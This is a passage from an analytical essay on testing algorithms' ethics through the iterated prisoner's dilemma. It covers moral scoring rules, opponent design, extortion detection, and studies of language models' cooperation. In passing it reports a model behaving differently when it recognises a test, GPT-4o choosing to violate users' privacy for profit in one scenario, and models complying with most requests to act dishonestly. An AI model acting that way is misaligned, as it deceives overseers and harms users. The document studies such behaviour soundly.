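| Tit for Tat | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Grudger | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

(The cooperation rate here leaves out games against a copy.)

Always Cooperate ranks first by cooperation rate, joint first by eigenjesus and third by eigenmoses. It differs from Tit for Tat only in how it treats Always Defect, which it keeps helping. This help raises its cooperation rate but adds nothing to its eigenjesus score, because Always Defect's own score is 0. Under eigenmoses, the help lowers Always Cooperate's score, while defecting against Always Defect raises Tit for Tat's.

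People disagree about whether kindness to wrongdoers deserves credit. Aaronson asks whether a woman who knowingly marries an unrepentant armed robber deserves praise for loving him despite his crimes, or blame for making them easier. Kindness to the wicked lowers a person's score under eigenmoses, whereas no kindness can do so under eigenjesus. Anyone who writes eigenmoses into a standard has therefore decided that an ethical agent should retaliate, which was one of the questions the standard was supposed to settle.

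Singer-Clark also scored a larger field of strategies. Aaronson reports that under eigenjesus, Always Cooperate ranked first and Always Defect last, as is mathematically guaranteed. Tit for Tat ranked in the middle, and more generous versions of it ranked higher. Under eigenmoses, Tit for Two Tats ranked first, Tit for Tat sixth, and Always Cooperate below the median. Always Defect ranked last again, though this was not mathematically guaranteed.

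### Responses that nobody provoked

Tit for Tat and Grudger tie under all four rules. Their rows in the table of cooperation rates are identical, so no formula that uses only the table could give them different scores. They play differently only when a partner defects and then goes back to cooperating, which none of the four players ever does.

Adding one player breaks the tie. Suppose that a fifth player defects in the second round of every game and cooperates in the other 199. Tit for Tat defects once in reply, so it cooperates with the newcomer in 99.5 per cent of rounds. Grudger defects from the third round to the last and cooperates in 1 per cent. Solving the equations again gives these scores:

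| | Eigenjesus | Eigenmoses |
|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Always Defect | 0.00 | −0.39 |
| Tit for Tat | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Grudger | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Newcomer | 0.53 | 0.39 |

Although Grudger's code hasn't changed, its eigenmoses score is now about the same as that of Always Cooperate. It still earns credit for defecting against Always Defect, but it loses about as much by punishing the newcomer for 198 rounds.

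A low score may therefore be better evidence about the agent than a high one, which may only mean that no opponent gave it an occasion to behave badly. To find out how an agent responds to a particular behaviour, the examiner has to include an opponent that behaves that way. A few simple opponents are enough to test most of what the four properties require.

| Opponent | Behaviour it brings out | Strategies it tells apart |
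|---|---|---|
| Cooperates in every round | Unprovoked defection | Tit for Tat and JOSS |
| Defects once, then cooperates | Retaliation and return to cooperation | Always Cooperate, Tit for Tat and Grudger |
| Defects every other round | Tolerance of repeated exploitation | Tit for Tat and Tit for Two Tats |
| Plays Tit for Tat, after the examiner has turned one of the agent's moves into a defection | Acceptance of deserved retaliation | Tit for Tat and Contrite Tit for Tat |

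No list of this kind can be complete. A program could play Tit for Tat for 200 rounds and then always defect, or begin exploiting a partner only after being forgiven three times. The examiner can rule out only the misconduct she has thought of, and only in games as long as the ones she has run.

### A majority that is cruel to a minority

In eigenjesus and eigenmoses, the other players also affect the scores by acting as judges. Aaronson imagines a population in which 98 per cent are always kind to one another and always cruel to the other 2 per cent, whom they recognise by a trivial feature such as a long nose. The 2 per cent are kind to one another and cruel to the majority in return.

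With 100 people, each recalculation of eigenjesus multiplies the majority's credits by 98 and the minority's by 2. The minority's share soon shrinks to almost nothing, and each member of the majority ends with a score of 0.10 and each member of the minority with 0. Under eigenmoses the scores are 0.10 and −0.10. The two groups score differently even though everyone follows the same rule of being kind to their own group and cruel to the other.

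Even if the groups had 51 and 49 members, the 51 would get all the credit under eigenjesus and positive scores under eigenmoses. If three more people then joined the smaller group, the result would reverse, although none of the original hundred had treated anyone differently. The eigenmoses equations would still hold if every score changed sign, so they do not determine which group is good. The larger group gets the positive scores because everyone starts with equal credit.

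Aaronson accepts that this result would make modern people uncomfortable, though he thinks many people saw morality this way for much of history. In a comment on the post, the computer scientist Luca Trevisan objected more sharply that the metrics do not distinguish a crime syndicate that the majority hates for its crimes from an ethnic minority of the same size that the majority hates for being different. This is because they do not measure who started the conflict. The same problem arises with two players. If one defects in round 100 and the other retaliates in round 101, each has cooperated in 199 of 200 rounds, and all four rules give them the same score.

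In reply, Aaronson redefined a moral agent as one that starts defecting only against agents it has good reason to believe are immoral. This definition takes account of time and knowledge, so someone who shuns a stranger because of his looks acts badly even if the stranger later turns out to be a villain. Aaronson left open when an agent must forgive one that has reformed, and whether it is required or only permitted to defect against immoral agents.

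The new definition is a clear improvement, but it depends mostly on what counts as a "good reason". If two groups defect on each other from the first round, each can justify itself by pointing to the other's conduct. An examiner can at least check what a player could have known at the time. A player who defects against a stranger in the first round cannot be responding to the stranger's record, unless the player had some way of learning how the stranger had treated others. Singer-Clark's players had no such way, so even under eigenmoses they could not refuse to help someone who was kind to them and cruel to everybody else.

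Rebecca Goldstein raises a different objection in *Plato at the Googleplex*, where Plato visits Google and an engineer tells him that a ranking algorithm can settle what justice is. Plato gets the engineer to admit that choosing among the possible algorithms already involves moral choices. Aaronson agrees, but points out that Google's engineers also needed some idea of importance before they could rank pages, and that people find the rankings useful anyway. This reply is fair but limited, because a searcher who gets a bad ranking can try another page, while a minority with a bad moral score may have nowhere to appeal.

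### Averaging over every opponent

Molnar, Hammond and Fu (2023), in *Reactive means in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, criticise Singer-Clark's metrics for ignoring mistakes and the order of events. Their most serious objection is that a player's moral score depends on which opponents it happens to meet, so they propose averaging its behaviour over every possible opponent of a certain kind.

They consider strategies that respond only to the other player's last move. Such a strategy has a probability *p* of cooperating after the other player cooperates and a probability *q* of cooperating after a defection. The opponents' two probabilities are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Molnar and colleagues measure four things, each meant to capture a common idea of justice:

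- *Niceness* is the chance that, once both players have cooperated in the same round, the other player is the first to defect alone.
- *Cooperation* is how often the player cooperates in the long run.
- *Responsiveness* is *p* − *q*, or how much better the player treats cooperators than defectors.
- *Reciprocity* is how often the player's move matches the other player's previous one.

The average for niceness is 1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ln(1 − *p*). A player who cooperates after 90 per cent of the other player's cooperations (*p* = 0.9) scores 0.74, and one who cooperates after 99 per cent scores 0.95. The other averages have similar but longer formulas. The Bully in the table below defects on cooperators and cooperates with defectors.

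| | Niceness | Cooperation | Responsiveness | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Tit for Tat | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Generous Tit for Tat (*q* = 1/3) | 1 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Always Defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Bully | 0 | 0.50 | −1 | 0 |

Four separate scores are more informative than one. They let an examiner see that Always Cooperate is kind but undiscerning and that Tit for Tat is discerning but unkind, without first deciding whether kindness or discernment matters more.

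Molnar and colleagues also correlated each measure with the points that strategies earned, and found −0.99 for cooperation, −0.72 for niceness and about −0.07 for the other two. On these figures, kind strategies score badly and reciprocating ones neither gain nor lose much. The mix of opponents explains much of this apparent conflict with Axelrod's advice. Because the opponents' two probabilities are independent, half of them are more likely to cooperate after a defection than after a cooperation, whereas few people reward being cheated as often as they punish it. Against these opponents, Always Defect averages 3 points a round, Tit for Tat 2.19 and Always Cooperate 1.5.

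The method therefore tests every algorithm against the same pool of opponents, though not a realistic one. A fixed pool is an advantage in a standard, because an algorithm's score cannot change when a competitor enters a different algorithm. The main limitation is that the pool leaves out strategies whose next move depends on their own last move as well as their partner's, such as Grudger and the extortionate and generous algorithms. Molnar and colleagues suggest averaging over all memory-one strategies as a next step.

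### Detecting extortion from play

In *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Knight and his colleagues start from the record of an actual game. They count how often the agent cooperated after each of the four outcomes of a round, then measure how close these four frequencies are to those of an extortionate strategy.

Let *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and *p*₄ be the probabilities of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD. With Axelrod's points, a strategy is extortionate if

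*p*₁ = (2(*p*₂ + *p*₃) + 1)/3, *p*₄ = 0 and *p*₂ + *p*₃ < 1.

The extortionate algorithm from the 2017 proposal fits exactly, since (2 × 7/13 + 1)/3 = 9/13. Tit for Tat meets the first two conditions but not the third, because its *p*₂ and *p*₃ add to 1.

A short record can hide an extortionate strategy. In one example, the strategy (8/9, 1/2, 1/3, 0), which takes two points above mutual defection for each one its partner gets, plays 20 rounds against a player who alternates between cooperating and defecting. It cooperates after both of the CC rounds, one of five CD rounds, three of eight DC rounds and none of four DD rounds, so its estimated probabilities of cooperating are (1, 0.2, 0.375, 0). Given the last three estimates, the formula for extortion would require *p*₁ to be 0.72 rather than 1, so a test that demanded an exact match would miss the extortion.

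The remedy is to look for the nearest set of four numbers that does fit. Here it is (0.85, 0.30, 0.475, 0). The differences from the estimates are 0.15, 0.10, 0.10 and 0, and their squares add up to 0.0425. The nearest fit also implies a multiple, in this case 1.94, which is close to the true value of 2. The same calculation for the familiar strategies, using their exact probabilities, gives:

| | Squared distance from the nearest fit | Multiple |
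|---|---|---|
| Extortionate algorithm | 0 | 3 |
| Tit for Tat | 0 | 1 |
| Always Defect | 0.06 | −2.89 |
| Generous algorithm | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Grudger | 0.24 | 16 |
| Always Cooperate | 1.24 | 0.06 |

An agent is suspected of extortion if the distance is small and the multiple is above 1. The second condition matters because Always Defect is almost as close to the extortionate strategies as the 20-round sample was. Knight and colleagues do not propose a limit for the distance. A limit of 0.1 would flag the sample but not Grudger, whereas 0.3 would flag both.

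The method was tested on matches of 2,000 rounds, each repeated 60 times. For a strategy built to take three points for each one it allowed its opponent, the method recovered a multiple of 3.002. In some pairings, about ten rounds were enough to tell whether a strategy was of this kind. Others took much longer, and the paper warns that certainty may require a large number of rounds.

The researchers' trained strategies again exploited only weaker players, so an examiner who used only strong opponents would have found nothing wrong. The choice of opponent can also leave gaps in the record. Against a partner who always cooperates, an agent never reaches CD or DD, so the record has no responses to those outcomes. The researchers fill such gaps with the agent's overall rate of cooperation. This is a reasonable guess in a large study, but in a test it could hide what the examiner wants to know.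 If Tit for Tat plays only against Always Cooperate, its overall rate is 1, and the completed estimate is (1, 1, 1, 1), which is Always Cooperate. It would be better to report the entry as unknown and run another game.

### What a sound test would specify

A standard should list the opponents in advance and use the same ones for every algorithm. The list should include the simple provocations, some weak players who never retaliate, and some who behave like the people the algorithm will deal with. If the scores depend on an average over opponents, the standard also has to specify how much each one counts.

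The number of chances an agent has to show a behaviour matters more than the number of rounds. An agent that forgives one defection in a hundred has about a 95 per cent chance of forgiving at least one in 300. If the opponent defects in one round out of ten, it takes 3,000 rounds to record 300 defections. Opening moves are harder to study because each game has only one. The examiner needs about 60 separate games to have the same chance of catching an agent that opens with a defection 5 per cent of the time.

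Noise helps with some of this, since mistakes eventually take the players into all four situations. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) uses a small error rate to make the players' long-run scores independent of the first round. This is convenient for measuring retaliation, but it means that an examiner can't learn from those scores how an agent opens. Noise also makes perfectly nice agents defect. If 1 per cent of moves go wrong, a player that intends to cooperate in all 200 rounds has an 87 per cent chance of defecting at least once. The examiner should therefore introduce the mistakes herself, record which moves she changed, and judge niceness by the moves the agent chose.

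Thresholds and error rates belong together. Suppose that a standard lets an agent forgive up to a third of defections, the safe limit in a long game with Axelrod's points, and that the examiner wants to catch agents that forgive half. She could provoke the agent 20 times and fail it if it forgives more than eight. This would wrongly fail about 19 per cent of agents that forgive exactly a third and wrongly pass about 25 per cent of those that forgive half. With 100 provocations and a limit of 41, both errors fall to about 4 per cent. (She would also have to settle which moves count as forgiving, since published formulas differ.)

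Which error is worse depends on the use. Failing a sound algorithm costs its maker money, but passing a bad one for use in a hospital or a bank may do other people much greater harm. For those uses, the standard could reasonably set a stricter limit on wrongful passes and accept more false alarms. The standard should also state the error rates for the test as a whole. If an agent must pass on each of four properties, and each check wrongly fails 4 per cent of sound agents independently of the others, about 15 per cent of sound agents will fail at least one.

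## How language models behave in repeated games

An experimenter can have a language model play the repeated prisoner's dilemma by describing the rules and earlier moves in words and asking the model for its next move. Researchers can then score the model on Axelrod's properties, as they would any other program. They have done so for dozens of models, most of which already have successors.

Fontana and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in 2024. Newer models have since superseded all three. The researchers ran 100 games of 100 rounds each for every opponent. Each opponent cooperated at random with a fixed probability, ranging from 0 (never) to 1 (always).

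The researchers showed the models only the last ten rounds because Llama 2 behaved oddly when it received the full history of the game. Against an opponent that always defected, it stopped cooperating within about ten rounds, then gradually started again and cooperated fully after round 50. When it saw only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. A test that supplied the full history might therefore have made Llama 2 look extremely forgiving.

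Llama 3 was far less forgiving than Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. It cooperated in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds with any opponent that ever defected, but in almost all rounds with the one that never did. Llama 2 hardly cooperated with opponents that defected more than half the time, but cooperated much more once they cooperated in about two thirds of rounds. GPT-3.5 cooperated 20 to 40 per cent of the time even with hostile opponents.

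All three models rarely defected first, although this is easy against an opponent that defects often. The forgiveness scores are also hard to interpret, because a random opponent does not react to the model. With Axelrod's points, always defecting against an opponent that cooperates 90 per cent of the time earns an average of 4.6 points a round, while always cooperating earns 2.7. Fontana and colleagues had told the models to get as many points as possible in the long run, and Llama 3 may simply have followed this instruction best.

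### Responses to defection

GPT-4 also seems to have been unforgiving, like the Grudger strategy. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports an earlier finding that after the other player defected once, GPT-4 defected in every later round, even if that player went back to cooperating.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, used opponents that do react. They ran seven tournaments in which successful players multiplied from one phase to the next. In six of them, two models played each other and ten classic strategies, including Tit for Tat and Grudger. The seventh brought together small models from three companies, a program that tried to infer its opponent's strategy, and a random player. The models cooperated at these rates after each outcome, with the model's own move first:

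| | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

All three almost always kept up mutual cooperation, but they differed greatly after a defection. Suppose that a partner defects once and then cooperates for good, and that the model retaliates. At these rates it would go on defecting for an average of 1.5 rounds if it were Claude 3 Haiku, 3 rounds if it were GPT-4o mini and 6 if it were Gemini 2.5 Flash. Tit for Tat would defect once. (This is a rough estimate, because the DC column also includes rounds after the model defected without provocation.)

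Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini were also lenient enough for an opponent to exploit. The game had a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, and a player in such a game can safely forgive only about 26 per cent of defections.

Newer models forgive much less. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, most of them ten rounds long. Each model was told the number of rounds, and the two moves were labelled only with neutral letters. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated and how Affonso classified them.

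| | After the other player cooperated | After the other player defected | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | Grudge-holder |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | Grudge-holder |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Unconditional defector |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | None of these |

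The classification depends on the column for defections, where grudge-holders should have the lower numbers, yet GPT-4.1 forgave less often than Gemini 3 Pro. This column also cannot identify a grudge, because a grudge shows only after the other player has gone back to cooperating, and Affonso's figures do not separate those rounds from the rest. They do show that GPT-5 Nano hardly reacted to its opponents and that Llama 3.3 treated defectors slightly better than cooperators.

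Researchers can also ask a model for a whole strategy instead of one move at a time. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), four models from three companies described strategies in words, and the researchers turned these into programs. They found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and instructions. An examiner can both read such a program and watch it play. However, a model that describes a cooperative strategy may not cooperate when it chooses each move itself.

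### How much longer the game will last

The models also differ in how they respond to the approaching end of a game. Payne and Alloui-Cros told the models the chance that a match would end after each round, and varied that chance between tournaments.

| Chance of ending after each round | GPT-4o mini cooperated | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 85% |
| 25% | 87% | 77% |
| 75% | 96% | 2% |

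The last row is the only one where another round is too unlikely to make steady cooperation with Tit for Tat worthwhile. Gemini 2.5 Flash adapted to this and ended with 16 of the 24 places in the population. GPT-4o mini cooperated more than ever and was extinct by the third phase. The two models were almost equally cooperative in the longest games, so testing them only in those games would have missed this difference.

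The models also had to give a reason for each move, which produced nearly 32,000 short explanations. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models classify a tenth of them. Gemini mentioned how long the game might last in about 95 per cent of its explanations and the OpenAI models in 76 per cent. In the tournament with the shortest games, GPT-4o mini mentioned this in 3 of the 10 explanations on which both classifiers agreed. One explanation mentioned the 75 per cent chance of the game ending but still favoured cooperation because it "could foster trust".

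Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that this reasoning affected the moves. That is plausible for Gemini, whose behaviour changed with the length of the game, in line with its explanations. But a model could also choose a move first and then write a reason to fit it. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

In Affonso's games, the models knew that the tenth round was the last. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 almost always cooperated in the first round and still cooperated in about 57 per cent of tenth rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87 per cent of first rounds and more than half of ninth rounds, but never in the tenth. People cooperate in about 10 to 20 per cent of last rounds, according to the research Affonso cites.

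Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may just not have reasoned backwards from the last round. Either way, an examiner who stopped every game without warning would miss this difference between the models. Tests should include some games with a known end, because many real contracts have one.

### Comparisons with people

The 25 models Affonso tested cooperated between 1.5 and 71.5 per cent of the time. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time when they play a single round, which is near the middle of this range. The comparison is loose, because the models played repeated games, where players have more reason to cooperate.

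Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, compared five small open models with people who had played 100 rounds in an earlier experiment. The people cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner but 28.5 per cent when their partners kept changing. We would expect this if people relied on reciprocity, since a stranger cannot repay them later.

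Most of the models did not make this distinction. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round under both conditions. Gemma's cooperation rate fell only from 93 to 88 per cent when its partners supposedly changed, and Phi Mini's rose from 28 to 50 per cent.

Gao and Raffo's results call for caution because they ran no statistical tests and told each model that it was a human with limited ability to work out the best strategy. In the condition with changing partners, the model actually played against an agent without memory. Qwen scored 300 points in 100 rounds, which means its opponent never defected, so the result does not show whether Qwen cooperates unconditionally or would retaliate against any defection.

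Singh and colleagues compared models with people more directly, by changing the opponent's strategy mid-game. They first played language models against 240 classical strategies, in games that either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5 per cent chance of ending after each round. They report that the models, which they do not name, did at least as well as the best of these strategies, rarely defected first, and retaliated but also forgave.

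Ten people then took part in the experiment with changing strategies. On average, people needed 5.4 rounds to adapt and the best model needed 3.7. Singh and colleagues accordingly claim in their abstract that models rival or surpass people, but say in their introduction that models adapt more slowly. They also conclude that people cooperated more after the change, although their figures are 62.3 per cent for people and 66.8 per cent for the model.

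Some of the scores are puzzling as well. Against an opponent with a fixed strategy, people reportedly cooperated 78.5 per cent of the time and averaged 4.12 points a round. A player can get at most 3 points from a round in which she cooperates and 5 from any other, so the most she could average at that rate is

3 × 0.785 + 5 × 0.215 = 3.43.

The two figures therefore cannot describe the same rounds. The study had only ten participants and its conclusions contradict each other, so it does not settle whether models or people adapt better.

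### Generations, payoffs and languages

In Affonso's comparison, OpenAI's small models became much less cooperative from one generation to the next, while Google's became more cooperative. This suggests that a score does not measure a stable trait, so an examiner may not be able to rely on a single test of a model.

| OpenAI | Cooperation | Google | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% |
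| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% |

Affonso writes that a company replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would get a model that "defects 33 times more frequently". In the table, however, cooperation fell to an eighth of its earlier rate and defection nearly doubled. The change is still large enough to turn a cooperative purchasing agent into one that almost never cooperates.

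Comparisons between small and large models are less reliable. The 16 mostly smaller models played five games per pairing, against one another and against fixed strategies. The nine larger models played only fixed strategies, one game against each. A model that reciprocates will cooperate more if its opponents do, so the difference in opponents may explain part of the gap in cooperation between Anthropic's small models (about 40 per cent) and its large ones (about 70 per cent). The numbers of games reported for the two groups also add up to about 6,000 more than the stated total.

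The same model can score differently when only the size of the payoffs changes. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, multiplied all the payoffs in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by 0.1, 1 or 10. This leaves the choice between cooperating and defecting unchanged, because the payoffs keep the same proportions. Yet GPT-4o defected more when the payoffs were small, and Mistral Large defected more when they were large. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no consistent pattern.

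The researchers call the numbers payoffs when they describe the game and penalties when they report the results. They say Option A was defection, which is true only if the numbers are penalties. If they were payoffs, Option A would be the cooperative move. The researchers suspect that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes made a similar mistake in the Vietnamese version with the smallest numbers, and tried to make its penalties as large as possible. A model that misread the instructions in this way would look uncooperative or extremely generous.

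Penalties also varied by language. Models that incurred low penalties in English often incurred higher ones in Vietnamese, and vice versa. Huynh and colleagues also used a one-line instruction to give each model a cooperative or selfish personality in a related game, where three players could pay into a common fund. With selfish personalities, all three models contributed in no more than about 2 per cent of rounds. With cooperative ones, GPT-4o contributed much more in English than in Vietnamese, while Mistral Large behaved almost the same in both.

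The researchers trained a program to identify the models' strategies, using examples of four simple ones. One of these was Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, which repeats its last move after earning 3 or 5 points and otherwise switches. GPT-4o resembled this strategy most often, in 34 per cent of the cases they analysed. The program could not have identified Grudger, the strategy that Llama 3 resembled most in the 2024 study, because it was not among the four.

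### The same game as a moral choice

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models act differently when the moves have an obvious moral meaning. Nine models played the prisoner's dilemma and a game with a common fund, first in neutral terms and then as stories about honouring a contract, protecting privacy and avoiding pollution. The researchers did not tell the models what goal to pursue.

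In one story, the model runs a company that competes with another for users. If both companies respect their users' privacy, they share the market equally. If only one violates it, that company gets 75 per cent of the users. If both violate it, watchdogs notice and fewer people sign up with either. In a sample answer, GPT-4o decided to violate privacy to maximise profit.

All nine models behaved more morally in the stories than in the neutral games, though none acted morally throughout. Their average rates of cooperation ranged from 0 to 34 per cent in the neutral games and from 7.9 to 76.3 per cent in the stories. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and OpenAI's o3-mini all cooperated about 20 per cent of the time in the neutral games, but their rates in the stories were 68, 49 and 47 per cent respectively.

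These scores do not reward Axelrod's properties. The opponents either always cooperated or always defected, and every defection lowered the model's score, even if it was a response to the opponent's defection. Tit for Tat would have scored only about 50 per cent, and Always Cooperate 100 per cent. Penalising retaliation is reasonable in the story about privacy, because a company that retaliates by violating its own users' privacy harms people who have done nothing to it.

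Two models appear in several of these studies, which makes it possible to compare their rates of cooperation.

| | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Payne and Alloui-Cros, long games | 88% | 85% |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros, very short games | 96% | 2% |
| Affonso | 50% | 29% |
| Backmann and colleagues, neutral games | 33% | 18% |
| Backmann and colleagues, stories | 76% | 30% |

One model's cooperation rate runs from 2 to 85 per cent, so it is not much use as a description of that model. Some disagreement between the rows is expected, because the games and opponents differed and Backmann and colleagues used a preview version of Gemini. The order is more stable, since GPT-4o mini cooperated more in every row. The nine models in Backmann and colleagues' study also ranked much the same in the neutral games as in the stories, with a rank correlation of about 0.91 (1 would mean an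 identical order).

Game scores may therefore be better for comparing models than for predicting how often a given model will cooperate. Even the ranking of models may not hold, because GPT-4o and Mistral Large reacted in opposite ways when the size of the payoffs changed.

### Training on moral rewards

According to *MoralReason* (2025), Tennant and colleagues tried in 2024 to give models better dispositions by training them on repeated games with several kinds of reward. Some rewards were based on utilitarianism, which judges an action by its consequences for everyone, and others on deontology, which judges it by rules or duties.

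The choice of reward can determine whether the model learns to retaliate. If a utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' points, cooperating brings 6 instead of 5 when the other player cooperates, and 5 instead of 2 when the other player defects. A model that considers each round separately should then learn to cooperate every time, and would fail the 2017 proposal's test for retaliation. A penalty for defecting on someone who has just cooperated would leave the model free to retaliate. Backmann and colleagues note earlier findings that ethical constraints can make models more cooperative but also easier for selfish agents to exploit.

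In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o on examples instead of rewards. They calculated the best choices for two imaginary players in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where one player moves after the other. One player was selfish. The other was what economists call *homo moralis*, who gives weight *κ* to what she would get if everyone acted as she does:

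utility = (1 − *κ*) × her points + *κ* × her points if both players made her move.

In a single round with Axelrod's points, where she already knows the other player's move, her choice depends on *κ*. If the other player has cooperated, cooperating is worth 3 to her and defecting 5 − 4*κ*, so she cooperates if *κ* is more than one half. If the other player has defected, cooperating is worth 3*κ* and defecting 1, so she cooperates if *κ* is more than one third. With a *κ* of 0.4 she would cooperate with defectors and defect on cooperators, and with a *κ* of 0.6 she would cooperate with everybody. She never reciprocates in such a game, whatever the value of *κ*. A model could therefore learn this moral theory perfectly and still lack reciprocity, one of the properties the 2017 proposal requires.

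Tennant and colleagues' trained model also applied its moral framework in other games, but *MoralReason* argues that these were too similar to the training games to prove that the training generalised. A better test would use tasks in which nobody earns points and no move has the label "cooperate". *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, a proposal by Chen, Hansen and Lu to certify AI systems, came closer to this by testing a trained GPT-4o for safety and social bias.

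### Predicting conduct outside the game

An untrained model's score could still predict how it will behave elsewhere, but the evidence so far comes mostly from other games. Affonso found that models that cooperated more also tended to trust more in games where one player hands over money and hopes to get some of it back. GPT-5 Nano scored 0.03 for trust and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.66.

The results on bargaining are contradictory. Affonso reports that Anthropic's cooperative models demanded less than OpenAI's newest ones, but also that a model's demands were unrelated to how much it cooperated. Affonso says no one has tested whether any of these tendencies carry over to conversations with real money at stake.

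The stories about contracts, privacy and pollution are closer to ordinary conduct than the neutral game is, and the models' ranking in the neutral game predicted their ranking in the stories well. But the models still chose between the same two moves with similar consequences, or decided how much to pay into a fund. None of these studies measured behaviour such as whether a model handling complaints will tell a customer about a refund she has not asked for, which a company would need to know before using it for that job.

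To test whether scores in the game predict conduct at work, researchers could score many models and then give them realistic tasks, with the instructions and tools that companies use. Judges who did not know the scores would record whether each model kept its promises, reported its own mistakes and treated customers fairly. The researchers would have to choose these measures in advance, because among dozens of measures a few will match the game scores by chance.

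With 25 models, a correlation would have to be at least about 0.4 to be clearly distinguishable from chance by the usual standard. The real requirement would be stricter, because models from the same company tend to resemble one another and do not count as independent cases. Affonso found that the developer was the best predictor of cooperation. The game would therefore have to predict conduct better than the developer's name does, or an examiner could save herself the trouble of playing it. The researchers should then repeat the comparison with the next generation of models. (They would also have to consider that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.)

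Honesty would be a good measure to include. Affonso cites research in which language models complied with 79 to 98 per cent of requests to act dishonestly, compared with 42 per cent for people. A model might score well in the game because it tends to go along with the other player, and the same tendency would make it more likely to lie when a user asks it to.

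## Motives, reasons and behaviour under observation

A language model that cooperates because it goes along with everyone makes the same moves as one that considers the other player's interests. Some philosophers don't mind this, because they think morality consists of conduct. Others think a test that ignores why an agent acts cannot test ethics.

### Morality without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that an agent can be morally good or evil without free will, feelings or any other mental state. In their account, an examiner decides what to observe and sets a threshold for it. The agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any of them violates it. For example, a hospital pump might learn from each patient's readings how much painkiller to give, with a threshold of 5 milligrams an hour. It would be good if it never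 exceeded that threshold, and evil if it gave 8 milligrams in an hour even once.

An agent, in their sense, responds to its surroundings, can change its state without outside prompting, and can change the rules by which it acts. Whether something meets these conditions depends on what the observer can see. To a nurse who sees only the doses, the pump seems to change its rules as it learns, while an engineer who can read the whole program sees one fixed procedure for learning. *Levels of abstraction and morality* criticises the three conditions and this dependence on the observer, and it does seem odd that the pump could be a moral agent for the nurse but not for the engineer. A defender can reply that some descriptions suit a purpose better than others, and that the nurse's is the right one for judging how the pump treats patients.

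Floridi and Sanders separate whether an agent's actions are good from whether it is responsible for them. On their view, a pump can be evil, absurd as that may sound, and a hospital can disconnect it without blaming it. This separation is disputed, and *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory* (Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri, 2026) examines it alongside the standard account of moral agency.

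This definition would suit the 2017 proposal, because engineers can compute with thresholds. If the examiner observes who defects first, for example, niceness becomes a threshold. But the definition doesn't help her choose what to observe. The pricing algorithms that kept their prices high would count as good if she observed how they treated each other and evil if she observed what customers paid. The definition is also very strict. An agent that violates the threshold on average once in 10,000 actions has a 63 per cent chance of counting as evil after its first 10,000.

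In 2018 the computer scientist Joanna Bryson defended another account that needs no inner states, in which ethics is the whole set of behaviour that maintains a society. One of her examples is yeast, which digests food outside its cells. One strain releases plenty of digestive enzymes, to its own disadvantage, and so feeds its neighbours, while another releases little and lives off the first. The first strain produces more than the group needs, and the species uses its food most efficiently when the two strains are mixed. An examiner who tested the cells one at a time would fail the free riders, even though the group does better with some of them.

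If ethics is a kind of behaviour, a behavioural test measures the right thing, but behaviour can also sustain a cruel society. Bryson accepts that the Nazis had an elaborate system of ethics, and says that anyone who compares societies has to specify a measure, such as how equal their members are. People who write standards for algorithms would also have to specify one. Bryson also advises against building machines that count as moral agents. She holds a machine's owners, operators or manufacturers responsible for what it does, so a company could not use her account to shift the blame to a program that had passed a test.

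### The moral Turing test

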